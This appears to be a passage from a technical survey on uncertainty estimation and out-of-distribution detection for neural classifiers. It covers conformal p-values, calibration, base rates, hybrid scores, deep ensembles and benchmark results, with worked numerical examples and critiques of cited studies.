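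None of these guarantees limits how many novel inputs the detector misses. Suppose the score is a random number that does not depend on the input. Its p-values are valid, and a threshold of 0.05 flags 5% of familiar inputs, but it also flags only 5% of novel ones. Likewise, if dogs are novel and the network gives them the same features as familiar cats, they get the same p-values as those cats.

Even with a useful score, a strict limit on false alarms can cause many misses. In the earlier example, 20 familiar inputs scored from 1 to 20, and four OOD inputs scored 12.5, 17.5, 18.5 and 30. With the familiar inputs as the calibration set, the p-values of the OOD inputs are 0.43, 0.19, 0.14 and 0.048. A p-value threshold of 0.05 catches one of the four, and a threshold of 0.2 catches three. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) notes the same trade-off and uses conformal methods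 only as a heuristic for generating artificial outliers during training.

Conformal methods can also produce a set of classes that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Each calibration image gets a score for how badly its correct label fits, for example one minus the softmax probability of that label. For a new image, the set includes every class whose score is below roughly the 90th percentile of the calibration scores. The guarantee doesn't cover novel classes, because the set can only include classes the classifier already knows.

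### Learning from held-out successes and failures

A p-value describes how unusual an input is, but a user may care more about whether the prediction is right. To estimate this, one runs the classifier on held-out labelled inputs, records which predictions are correct, and relates the results to the score s. Logistic regression assumes that

P(correct | s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − bs))),

and chooses a and b to make the observed successes and failures as probable as possible.

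Suppose the fit gives a = 3 and b = 0.5. A score of 2.25 then corresponds to an 87% chance of a correct prediction, a score of 6 to 50%, and a score of 36 to about 3 in 10 million. If no held-out input scored above 12, the last figure is an extrapolation, and the classifier may well be right about such an input if the unusual feature has nothing to do with the class. We can test the formula by sorting held-out predictions into bins by score and comparing its probabilities with the accuracy in each bin, but only at scores that occur in the held-out data.

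Hagen, Pazdernik and colleagues (2022), in *DBCal*, avoid assuming a particular curve. They compare the density of the network's outputs y for correct predictions with the density for all predictions. By Bayes' theorem,

P(correct | y) = (density of correct outputs at y) × (overall accuracy) / (density of all outputs at y).

For example, suppose 9,000 of 10,000 held-out predictions are correct. One small range of outputs contains 200 predictions, and 150 of them are correct. The range holds 1.67% of the correct predictions and 2% of all predictions, so the probability that a prediction in it is correct is 0.0167 × 0.9 / 0.02 = 0.75, the same as 150/200. Hagen and colleagues leave out the overall accuracy, 0.9 in this example. That is fine when comparing counts, but not when each density integrates to one.

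The method was tested on two classes of numbers, drawn from Gaussians with means 0 and 3, both with standard deviation 1. The densities were estimated with a histogram of 100 bins, and the results were checked on separate data. The estimated probabilities stayed within one percentage point of the actual accuracy in every bin, even before the network was trained.

This test had only two classes, so a single number determined the softmax output. With ten classes, the output has nine dimensions, too many for such a histogram, so one would have to apply the density comparison to a single uncertainty score or make further assumptions.

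Calibration also can't add information that the output lacks. In the two-Gaussian example, a network that becomes more confident with distance would give an input of 100 an output close to 1. That output falls in the same bin as the outputs for ordinary members of the second class, nearly all of which the network classifies correctly, so DBCal would report a probability close to 1 for an input that neither class would produce.

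Both methods assume that the relation between score and accuracy stays the same in use. Suppose 87% of held-out predictions with a score of 2.25 are correct. If the classifier now receives, for every ten familiar images with this score, one image from a class it has no label for, accuracy at that score falls to 8.7/11, or 79%.

The relation between a score and the probability of error can also change between tasks and models. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 uncertainty scores on four tasks and three small language models. The scores' ability to identify unsupported answers varied widely between tasks and models, and was often weak. The study did not test image classifiers, but its results are a reason to refit a conversion for each new task or model.

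### Base rates and thresholds

When novel inputs are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if its false-alarm rate is low. Suppose 1% of inputs are novel, and a detector catches 80% of them while flagging 5% of familiar inputs. Among 10,000 inputs, it catches 80 of the 100 novel ones and raises 495 false alarms on the 9,900 familiar ones, so 80 of its 575 alarms, or about 14%, are correct.

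In general, if r is the share of inputs that are novel,

P(novel | alarm) = r × catch rate / (r × catch rate + (1 − r) × false-alarm rate).

The same detector gives very different results as r changes.

| Share of inputs that are novel | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 14% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 50% | 94% |

The AUROC and the FPR at 95% TPR are the same in every row because neither depends on how common novel inputs are. This detector's FPR of 20% is better than most of the ImageNet results so far. Müller and Hein's average FPR for the normalised Mahalanobis distance is 34.9%, and at that rate only 12% of alarms would be correct if 1% of inputs were novel.

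A p-value of 0.005 likewise doesn't mean that the input has a 0.5% chance of being familiar. Calculating that chance requires knowing r and how often novel inputs get such a score. Bishop's novelty rule handled the same problem by assuming a constant density for novel inputs.

Whether a 14% success rate is acceptable depends on the cost of a miss relative to a review. Suppose reviewing an alarm costs 1 unit and always reveals whether the input is novel, while missing a novel input costs 50. Without the detector, the 100 novel inputs cost 5,000. With it, the 575 reviews and 20 misses cost 575 + 1,000 = 1,575. If a miss costs only 5, the detector raises the total from 500 to 675. As a rule, an input is worth reviewing when its probability of being novel exceeds the cost of a review divided by the cost of a miss.

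Rejecting too many inputs can also make a system look better than it is. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the example of a medical classifier that abstains on every image from a new scanner. It may be very accurate on the images it accepts, but it is useless for patients examined with that scanner.

When inputs arrive in batches, one can limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. To keep this rate at or below q, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values in a batch from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, and flags the inputs with the k smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues proved that the limit holds for conformal p-values on average over calibration sets, even though sharing a calibration set makes the p-values dependent.

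The procedure may need a very large calibration set. With 999 calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. In a batch of 10,000 with q = 0.1, the procedure then flags either no inputs or at least 100.

Some other standard procedures fail because the p-values share a calibration set. One is Fisher's test, which combines the p-values in a batch to decide whether the batch contains any outliers. Bates and colleagues showed that its false-alarm rate, nominally 5%, becomes 20.5% for large samples with three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs.

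### Combining familiarity and ambiguity

The simplest way to use a familiarity score, such as the Mahalanobis distance, together with softmax ambiguity is to set a separate threshold for each, much as DDU does. Users can then tell why the system flagged an input. An unfamiliar input may require a new class or more training data, while a sharper photograph may be enough if the input is familiar but ambiguous.

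Two thresholds used together produce more false alarms than either alone. If each flags 5% of ordinary inputs and the two scores are independent, together they flag 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. Setting each threshold to flag 2.5% keeps the total at or below 5%, whether or not the scores are independent.

Another option is to merge the scores. Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks*, propose HUQ, which they designed for tasks such as detecting toxic comments, where people often disagree about the right label. Distances and softmax uncertainties have different scales, so HUQ replaces each with its rank in a reference dataset. It uses one threshold for familiarity and another for ambiguity to choose among three formulas:

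- For a familiar and clear text, the score is the rank of its softmax uncertainty among the familiar reference texts only.
- For a familiar but ambiguous text, it is the rank of its softmax uncertainty among all reference texts.
- For an unfamiliar text, it is (1 − w) × the rank of its distance + w × the rank of its softmax uncertainty, both among all reference texts.

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. Vazhentsev and colleagues chose w and the two thresholds by testing many combinations on a fifth of the training data. They give the softmax some weight even for unfamiliar texts because a classifier can still make meaningful predictions about them.

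Suppose there are 100 reference texts, of which 20 count as familiar, and w is 0.5.

| New text | Distance rank | Softmax uncertainty rank | HUQ score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and clear | 10 | 12 (5 among familiar texts) | 5 |
| Familiar but ambiguous | 10 | 95 | 95 |
| Very unfamiliar, confident softmax | 98 | 30 | 64 |
| Somewhat unfamiliar and ambiguous | 64 | 64 | 64 |

The last two texts both score 64 for different reasons, and a user who sees only the score can't tell which reason applies. A system that rejects scores above 90 would accept the very unfamiliar text because the confident softmax offsets its large distance. A separate threshold of 90 on the distance rank would flag it.

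Ranks also discard the size of a difference, so a text slightly farther out than every reference text gets the same distance rank as one a thousand times farther out.

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested HUQ on eight text datasets. The table gives some of their results for one language model, ELECTRA, with the Mahalanobis distance as the familiarity score. Each number is the area under a curve that plots total errors against the share of texts accepted. Lower is better, and numbers are comparable only within a row.

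| Dataset | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis | HUQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox (toxic comments) | 27.2 | 11.8 | 11.3 |
| Jigsaw (toxic comments) | 112.1 | 101.0 | 95.1 |
| ImplicitHate | 380.2 | 386.1 | 386.0 |
| 20 News Groups | 433.4 | 436.3 | 383.2 |
| Amazon reviews | 3,529 | 4,693 | 3,551 |

HUQ did better than both of its components on six of the eight datasets, although some gains were small compared with the variation between training runs. On ParaDetox, for example, the gain over the Mahalanobis distance was 0.5 and the standard deviation of HUQ's result was 2.3. On Amazon, HUQ did almost as well as the softmax alone, even though the distance alone did much worse.

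The gains tended to be smallest where the test texts differed most from the training texts. Vazhentsev and colleagues suggest that most errors on those datasets come from unfamiliar texts, which a familiarity score already detects well. This explanation does not fit the Amazon reviews, where the familiarity score was by far the worst of the three. Elsewhere in the paper, they more plausibly attribute familiarity scores' weak results on this dataset to errors caused by ambiguity.

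One can also learn the combination from the classifier's mistakes. In *Density estimation in representation space to predict model uncertainty*, Ramalho and Miranda (2019) trained a small network to predict whether an ImageNet classifier was wrong. Its inputs were the features of an image's ten nearest neighbours, whether each neighbour's label matched the classifier's prediction, and the classifier's softmax confidence. The table gives AUROCs for detecting errors on ordinary validation images and for detecting images from ImageNet classes missing from the training set.

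| Score | Errors | Unknown classes |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.844 | 0.818 |
| Average neighbour distance | 0.772 | 0.816 |
| Share of neighbours that agree | 0.818 | 0.822 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.786 | 0.835 |
| Learned combination | 0.862 | 0.846 |

The combination did best at both tasks, though by small margins, without training on any examples of unknown classes. Its output looks like a probability of error, but Ramalho and Miranda tested only how well it ranks images. They also trained it on the mistakes the classifier made on its own training images. Classifiers usually make errors less often on those images than on new ones, so the output needs recalibrating on held-out data before it is used as an error rate.

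A merged score is most useful when the only possible response is to abstain, as in the systems for medical text that Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025) study. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025), rejecting predictions by total uncertainty worked better on a dataset of forest types than using aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty alone. When unfamiliar and ambiguous inputs call for different responses, the system should report both scores, even if it also uses a merged one to decide which cases to review first.

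## How the scores compare in tests

Most of the tests described so far compare scores of one kind with each other or with softmax confidence. Densities, distances and Bayesian error bars can be compared fairly only on the same data. Such comparisons usually include a *deep ensemble*, which is the standard against which scores that take less computation are judged, although it is not a classical method.

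### What a deep ensemble measures

A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights and a different order of training examples. Its prediction is the average of the networks' probabilities, and its epistemic uncertainty score is how much the networks disagree. Five networks need about five times as much storage as one, and about five times as much compute to train and run. A Mahalanobis distance needs only one network and one extra pass through the training data.

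Suppose two networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and "dog" the rest. Their averaged prediction gives "cat" 0.75 and has an entropy of 0.811 bits. The networks' own entropies average 0.720 bits, and the disagreement is the difference, 0.091 bits.

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, ask what this disagreement represents. All the networks see the same training set, so it shows how much the prediction depends on the random seed. It does not directly show how much the prediction would change with a different sample of data. To estimate both effects, they imitate new samples by giving the training examples random weights (a form of the *bootstrap*), and train several networks with different seeds on each reweighted dataset. The total disagreement then splits into

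disagreement between datasets + average disagreement between seeds on the same dataset.

In their experiments, the seeds accounted for most of the total, which they think explains why ensembles work well. They also prove that the bootstrap total approaches the Bayesian mutual information as the training set grows. However, the proof assumes that the data single out one setting of the weights, which is false for neural networks, if only because their hidden units are interchangeable.

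An ensemble cannot reveal a mistake that all its members share. If every cat in the training images is indoors and every dog is outdoors, the networks may all learn to rely on the background and classify a cat on a lawn as a dog.

### Synthetic data with known answers

Real datasets rarely come with the true class probabilities. In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) therefore generated two datasets, A and B, and trained classifiers on 250 to 10,000 points from each. Both datasets consist of points in a plane from two overlapping classes with known densities. The classes differ only in how far their points tend to lie from the origin.

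The tests compared four neural methods with two classical ones. The neural methods were an ordinary ensemble, an ensemble with a modified loss, evidential deep learning, and Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats a prediction with random hidden units switched off. The classical methods were a Gaussian process and a Dirichlet process mixture, which estimates the joint density of inputs and labels with a flexible number of clusters. The uncertainty score was the standard deviation of the predicted class probability.

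Where training points were plentiful, all six methods gave probabilities close to the true ones. Far outside the data, at 80 to 120 and 700 to 1,000 units from the origin, the ReLU networks generally gave one class a probability of almost 1, with almost no uncertainty. The Gaussian process gave about 0.5, with high uncertainty. The mixture's uncertainty was also high, but its probabilities moved from 0.5 towards 1 as the training set grew, possibly because of numerical errors.

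Hein and colleagues' theorem explains why each ReLU network becomes more confident with distance from the data. If all the networks in an ensemble favour the same class, their predictions eventually show almost no disagreement. For example, if their probabilities for that class average 0.999, the standard deviation cannot exceed 0.032, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Replacing the ReLU with a bounded unit only sometimes raised the uncertainty far from the data.

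The confident predictions may have been right. In dataset B, the generating formula gives the more widely spread class a probability of 0.95 at a distance of 20 and practically 1 at a distance of 100. The networks followed this trend closely in the sparse outer part of the test data. But they had no training points much farther out to confirm that the trend continued, and their uncertainty did not reflect this lack of data.

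Good calibration can even conflict with caution. Suppose s of N similar training inputs belong to class 1, and one estimates the probability of class 1 as

(s + α) / (N + 2α).

With α = 0, the estimate is the observed frequency, which is correct on average. But after a single example of class 1, the estimate is 1, with no uncertainty. With α = 1, the estimate is 1/2 before any examples and 2/3 after that one, but it has a bias towards 1/2 that fades as N grows. The average calibration error on ordinary test data differs little between the two, because most test inputs have many training inputs nearby.

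The classical methods also failed in some cases. When Grefsrud and colleagues gave both classes the same distribution, the Gaussian process's fitted variance shrank almost to zero as they added data, so its uncertainty estimates were close to zero everywhere. They warn against generalising from their few two-dimensional datasets. They also did not test the Laplace approximation or any distance in feature space, so the study provides little evidence of how those scores would perform on photographs.

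### Photographs

Hofman and colleagues tested 23 methods on photographs. The table gives the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, followed by the AUROC for foreign images similar to the training data ("near") and for those very different from it ("far"). The results are averages over three runs.

| Method | ImageNet: rejection | Near | Far | CIFAR-10: rejection | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
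| Plain softmax | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.993 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.994 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| DDU | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.995 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| SNGP | 0.892 | 0.752 | 0.767 | 0.991 | 0.847 | 0.884 |
| Laplace | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.993 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.997 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.997 | 0.918 | 0.952 |

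The credal wrapper also uses an ensemble, but it keeps the range of probabilities that the networks give each class, for example 0.6 to 0.9 for "cat", instead of only the average.

On CIFAR-10, DDU matched the deep ensemble's detection with a single network, as it did in Mukhoti and colleagues' tests. On ImageNet, it was worse than the plain softmax at detecting similar images. This may be because DDU fits a separate covariance matrix for each class over the 2,048 features of the ResNet-50 used in this test, and ImageNet has only about 1,300 training images per class.

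On ImageNet, the Laplace approximation detected foreign images as well as the ensemble did, but it was worse than the plain softmax at rejecting errors. On CIFAR-10, it detected foreign images slightly less well than the plain softmax. No single-network score in the table was a consistent substitute for an ensemble.

The table does not isolate the effect of the scores, because some methods also change the network. Temperature scaling cannot change a network's predicted classes, yet its rejection area on ImageNet was 0.013 below that of the plain softmax. Either the temperature made the ranking of errors worse or the underlying networks differed. A similar gap between two other methods may therefore not come from their uncertainty scores. The ImageNet results also come from one architecture, and distance scores varied widely across the 44 networks that Müller and Hein tested.

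The scores rank differently again on corrupted images. In Mucsányi and colleagues' comparison, the Mahalanobis distance was the best at detecting images corrupted at the severity used for tuning, but among the worst at giving wrong predictions higher uncertainty than correct ones.

### One ensemble, several formulas

The formula for disagreement matters even when the networks are the same. Hofman and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 tests, defining uncertainty as one minus the highest probability instead of as entropy. Disagreement is then the average gap between each network's highest probability and the probability it gives to the ensemble's chosen class. In the earlier example, both networks give "cat" the highest probability, so the disagreement is zero even though one assigns it 0.9 and the other 0.6.

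This change lowered the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 images from 0.901 to 0.799 for a deep ensemble and from 0.838 to 0.608 for Monte Carlo dropout. Both drops are larger than the gap between the best and worst methods in the "near" column for CIFAR-10. Error rejection hardly changed, because it used total uncertainty instead of disagreement.

An ensemble's spread is also a poor error bar for the true class probabilities. On three datasets with several human labels per image, Hofman and colleagues checked whether the ranges from ten networks contained the share of people who chose each class. For the credal wrapper, the ranges contained every class's share for only 3%, 23% and 30% of images. Some misses are unavoidable because a limited number of people labelled each image, but the results show that a useful ranking doesn't guarantee correct ranges.

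### Choosing examples to label

Scores that work well for detection can work badly for choosing which examples people should label next. Hofman and colleagues tested this on a tabular dataset, starting with 1,000 labelled examples and adding 1,000 in each of ten rounds. The table gives accuracy averaged over the whole process.

| Selection rule | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random choice, plain network | 0.875 |
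| Smallest gap between the top two softmax probabilities | 0.890 |
| Deep ensemble, epistemic uncertainty | 0.783 |
| DDU, epistemic uncertainty | 0.693 |
| Laplace, epistemic uncertainty | 0.574 |

All three epistemic scores did worse than random choice with a plain network. Total uncertainty did better for the same methods (0.857, 0.839 and 0.800), but still worse than random choice. Hofman and colleagues suggest that labels are most useful near the boundaries between classes, where aleatoric uncertainty is high.

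Density was the better guide in Mukhoti and colleagues' experiment with ambiguous digits, so the best rule depends on what the unlabelled pool contains.

On CIFAR-10, the ensemble reached 0.843, compared with 0.815 for the plain network with the softmax gap. Most of this advantage came from the ensemble being a better classifier, since it reached 0.815 even with randomly chosen examples.

### Distance scores for generated text

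Language models produce text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and have no fixed list of possible answers, so one cannot compute a mean for each class. Agnimo and colleagues adapt the Mahalanobis distance by averaging the model's hidden activations over all the tokens in a response to get one vector. They fit a single mean and covariance to responses from 1,000 training queries for each task, then measure how far a new response lies from that mean.

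Their relative version subtracts the distance to a second Gaussian fitted to general web text. It uses distances instead of squared distances, so unlike the relative distance for images, it isn't a log likelihood ratio. A third score, *robust density estimation*, compresses the vectors to fewer dimensions and estimates their covariance in a way that limits the influence of outliers.

The tests measured how well these scores identify *hallucinations*, which are statements not supported by the evidence the model should rely on. RAGTruth contains responses based on supplied documents, in which people have marked the unsupported passages. The other three tasks require the model to give short factual answers, give long factual answers, and say when a question is about something that does not exist. The table gives AUROCs averaged over three language models.

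| Score | RAGTruth | Short answers | Long answers | Nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Robust density | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Low probability of the response | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Number of tokens | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

The distance scores were among the worst of the 46 tested. On RAGTruth, counting tokens worked far better. An AUROC of 0.27 contains information, because reversing the score would give 0.73. But knowing to reverse it would require labelled examples, and on short answers the reversed score would still be no better than guessing.

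Agnimo and colleagues suggest that hallucinated text need not have unusual activations because it comes from the same model as any other response. That would explain an AUROC near 0.5, but not one far below it. Response length may explain the lower value, though the paper does not test this. For one model, the share of RAGTruth responses with a hallucination rose from 27% among the shortest fifth to 85% among the longest. Averaging over more tokens also smooths out fluctuations, which could bring longer responses closer to the mean. If tokens varied independently, a response of 200 tokens would have half the scatter of one with 50.

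Too little training data may be another problem. The three models have at least 4,096 activations per token in each layer, so a covariance matrix estimated from 1,000 responses has no inverse without a correction. A hint that the fit was poor comes from a version of HUQ that averages the rank of the distance with the rank of *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable the tokens are on average. Its AUROC equalled that of perplexity alone to two decimals on all four tasks. This would happen if almost every new response had a larger distance than all the training responses, because the distance ranks would then be nearly identical.

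The study therefore shows that this adaptation works badly, but it doesn't rule out other distance scores for text. It covers only three small models from 2023, and another language model judged the responses on three of the tasks. Changing the judge made little difference to the comparison, but the ranking of the scores varied widely between tasks. Agnimo and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. For the same model, τ averaged only 0.09 to 0.13 between tasks, compared with 0.30 to 0.71 between models on the same task.

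### A density score for laser-scanned terrain

Uncertainty scores can also help during training. In *Role-Based Effectiveness of an Epistemic Uncertainty Estimate in Training Models*, Krishnakumar and Sreevalsan-Nair (2026) label points in three-dimensional laser scans of terrain and streets as ground, buildings or other classes. For each point, they measure the variance of its neighbours' positions in three perpendicular directions and use these variances to describe the local shape. If the variances are 4, 3.6 and 0.04, the "planarity" is (3.6 − 0.04)/4 = 0.89, which suggests a flat surface such as a wall or roof.

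They then fit a Gaussian to the descriptors of each class in the training data. A point with low density has an unusual local shape, which they treat as a "proxy" for epistemic uncertainty. The calculation does not involve the network, so the score is not a posterior over the network's weights, and a given point would get the same score whether the network was well trained or untrained. This is useful for the experiment because the same scores can go into different networks.

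One version of the network receives the score as an extra input, and another uses it to weight each point in the training loss. Both were tested on four datasets, with separate training and test areas. Using the score increased the average overlap between predicted and true regions, and the networks detected some rare classes that the original network never predicted. However, uncertainty matched errors better in only half of the set-ups.

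The extra input gives the basic network no new information because it is computed from descriptors the network already has, but it may make a useful combination of them easier to learn. The descriptors linearity, planarity and sphericity always add up to 1, so a Gaussian that uses all three has a covariance matrix with no inverse, and the density depends on how one corrects the matrix.

### Tuning on the test's foreign data

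Many scores require choosing a layer, a number of neighbours or a covariance correction. Trying many options on the foreign test data and reporting the best one inflates the result, even if all the options are equally good.

Suppose 20 layers each have an average AUROC of 0.80 across many foreign datasets, but their results on any one dataset vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best layer on a given dataset will average about 0.84, but the same layer will average 0.80 on a new dataset. The apparent gain is larger than the deep ensemble's lead over the plain softmax in three of the four detection columns in the table of photograph results.

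Results from real layers are correlated, which reduces this effect. But some layers also suit particular foreign data, and tuning then exploits a real advantage that may not exist on other data. The same is true of the settings that Lee and colleagues tuned and the feature directions that Li and colleagues chose.

In *Revisiting Neural Activation Coverage for Uncertainty Estimation*, Franke, Förster and colleagues (2026) score uncertainty in regression, where a network predicts a number instead of a class. For each hidden unit, they multiply the activation by a gradient and build a histogram of the results on familiar data. An input counts as uncertain if its values fall in rarely filled bins, so the method estimates a one-dimensional density for each unit.

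They created foreign inputs for ten tabular datasets by shifting each feature by about four standard deviations. On six of the ten datasets, their score correlated more strongly with whether an input was foreign than either an ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout did. But they tuned its settings on foreign data generated for that purpose and describe no such tuning for the other two methods. The shift is also easy to detect. With ten independent features, it would raise the average squared Mahalanobis distance of the raw inputs from 10 to more than 160, so a simple distance would have been a useful comparison.

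On ordinary data, the same score had the weakest correlation with prediction errors on seven of the ten datasets. Franke and colleagues see this as evidence that the score responds mainly to foreign inputs. This is a serious weakness for finding errors, and tuning the settings only for foreign inputs did not penalize it.
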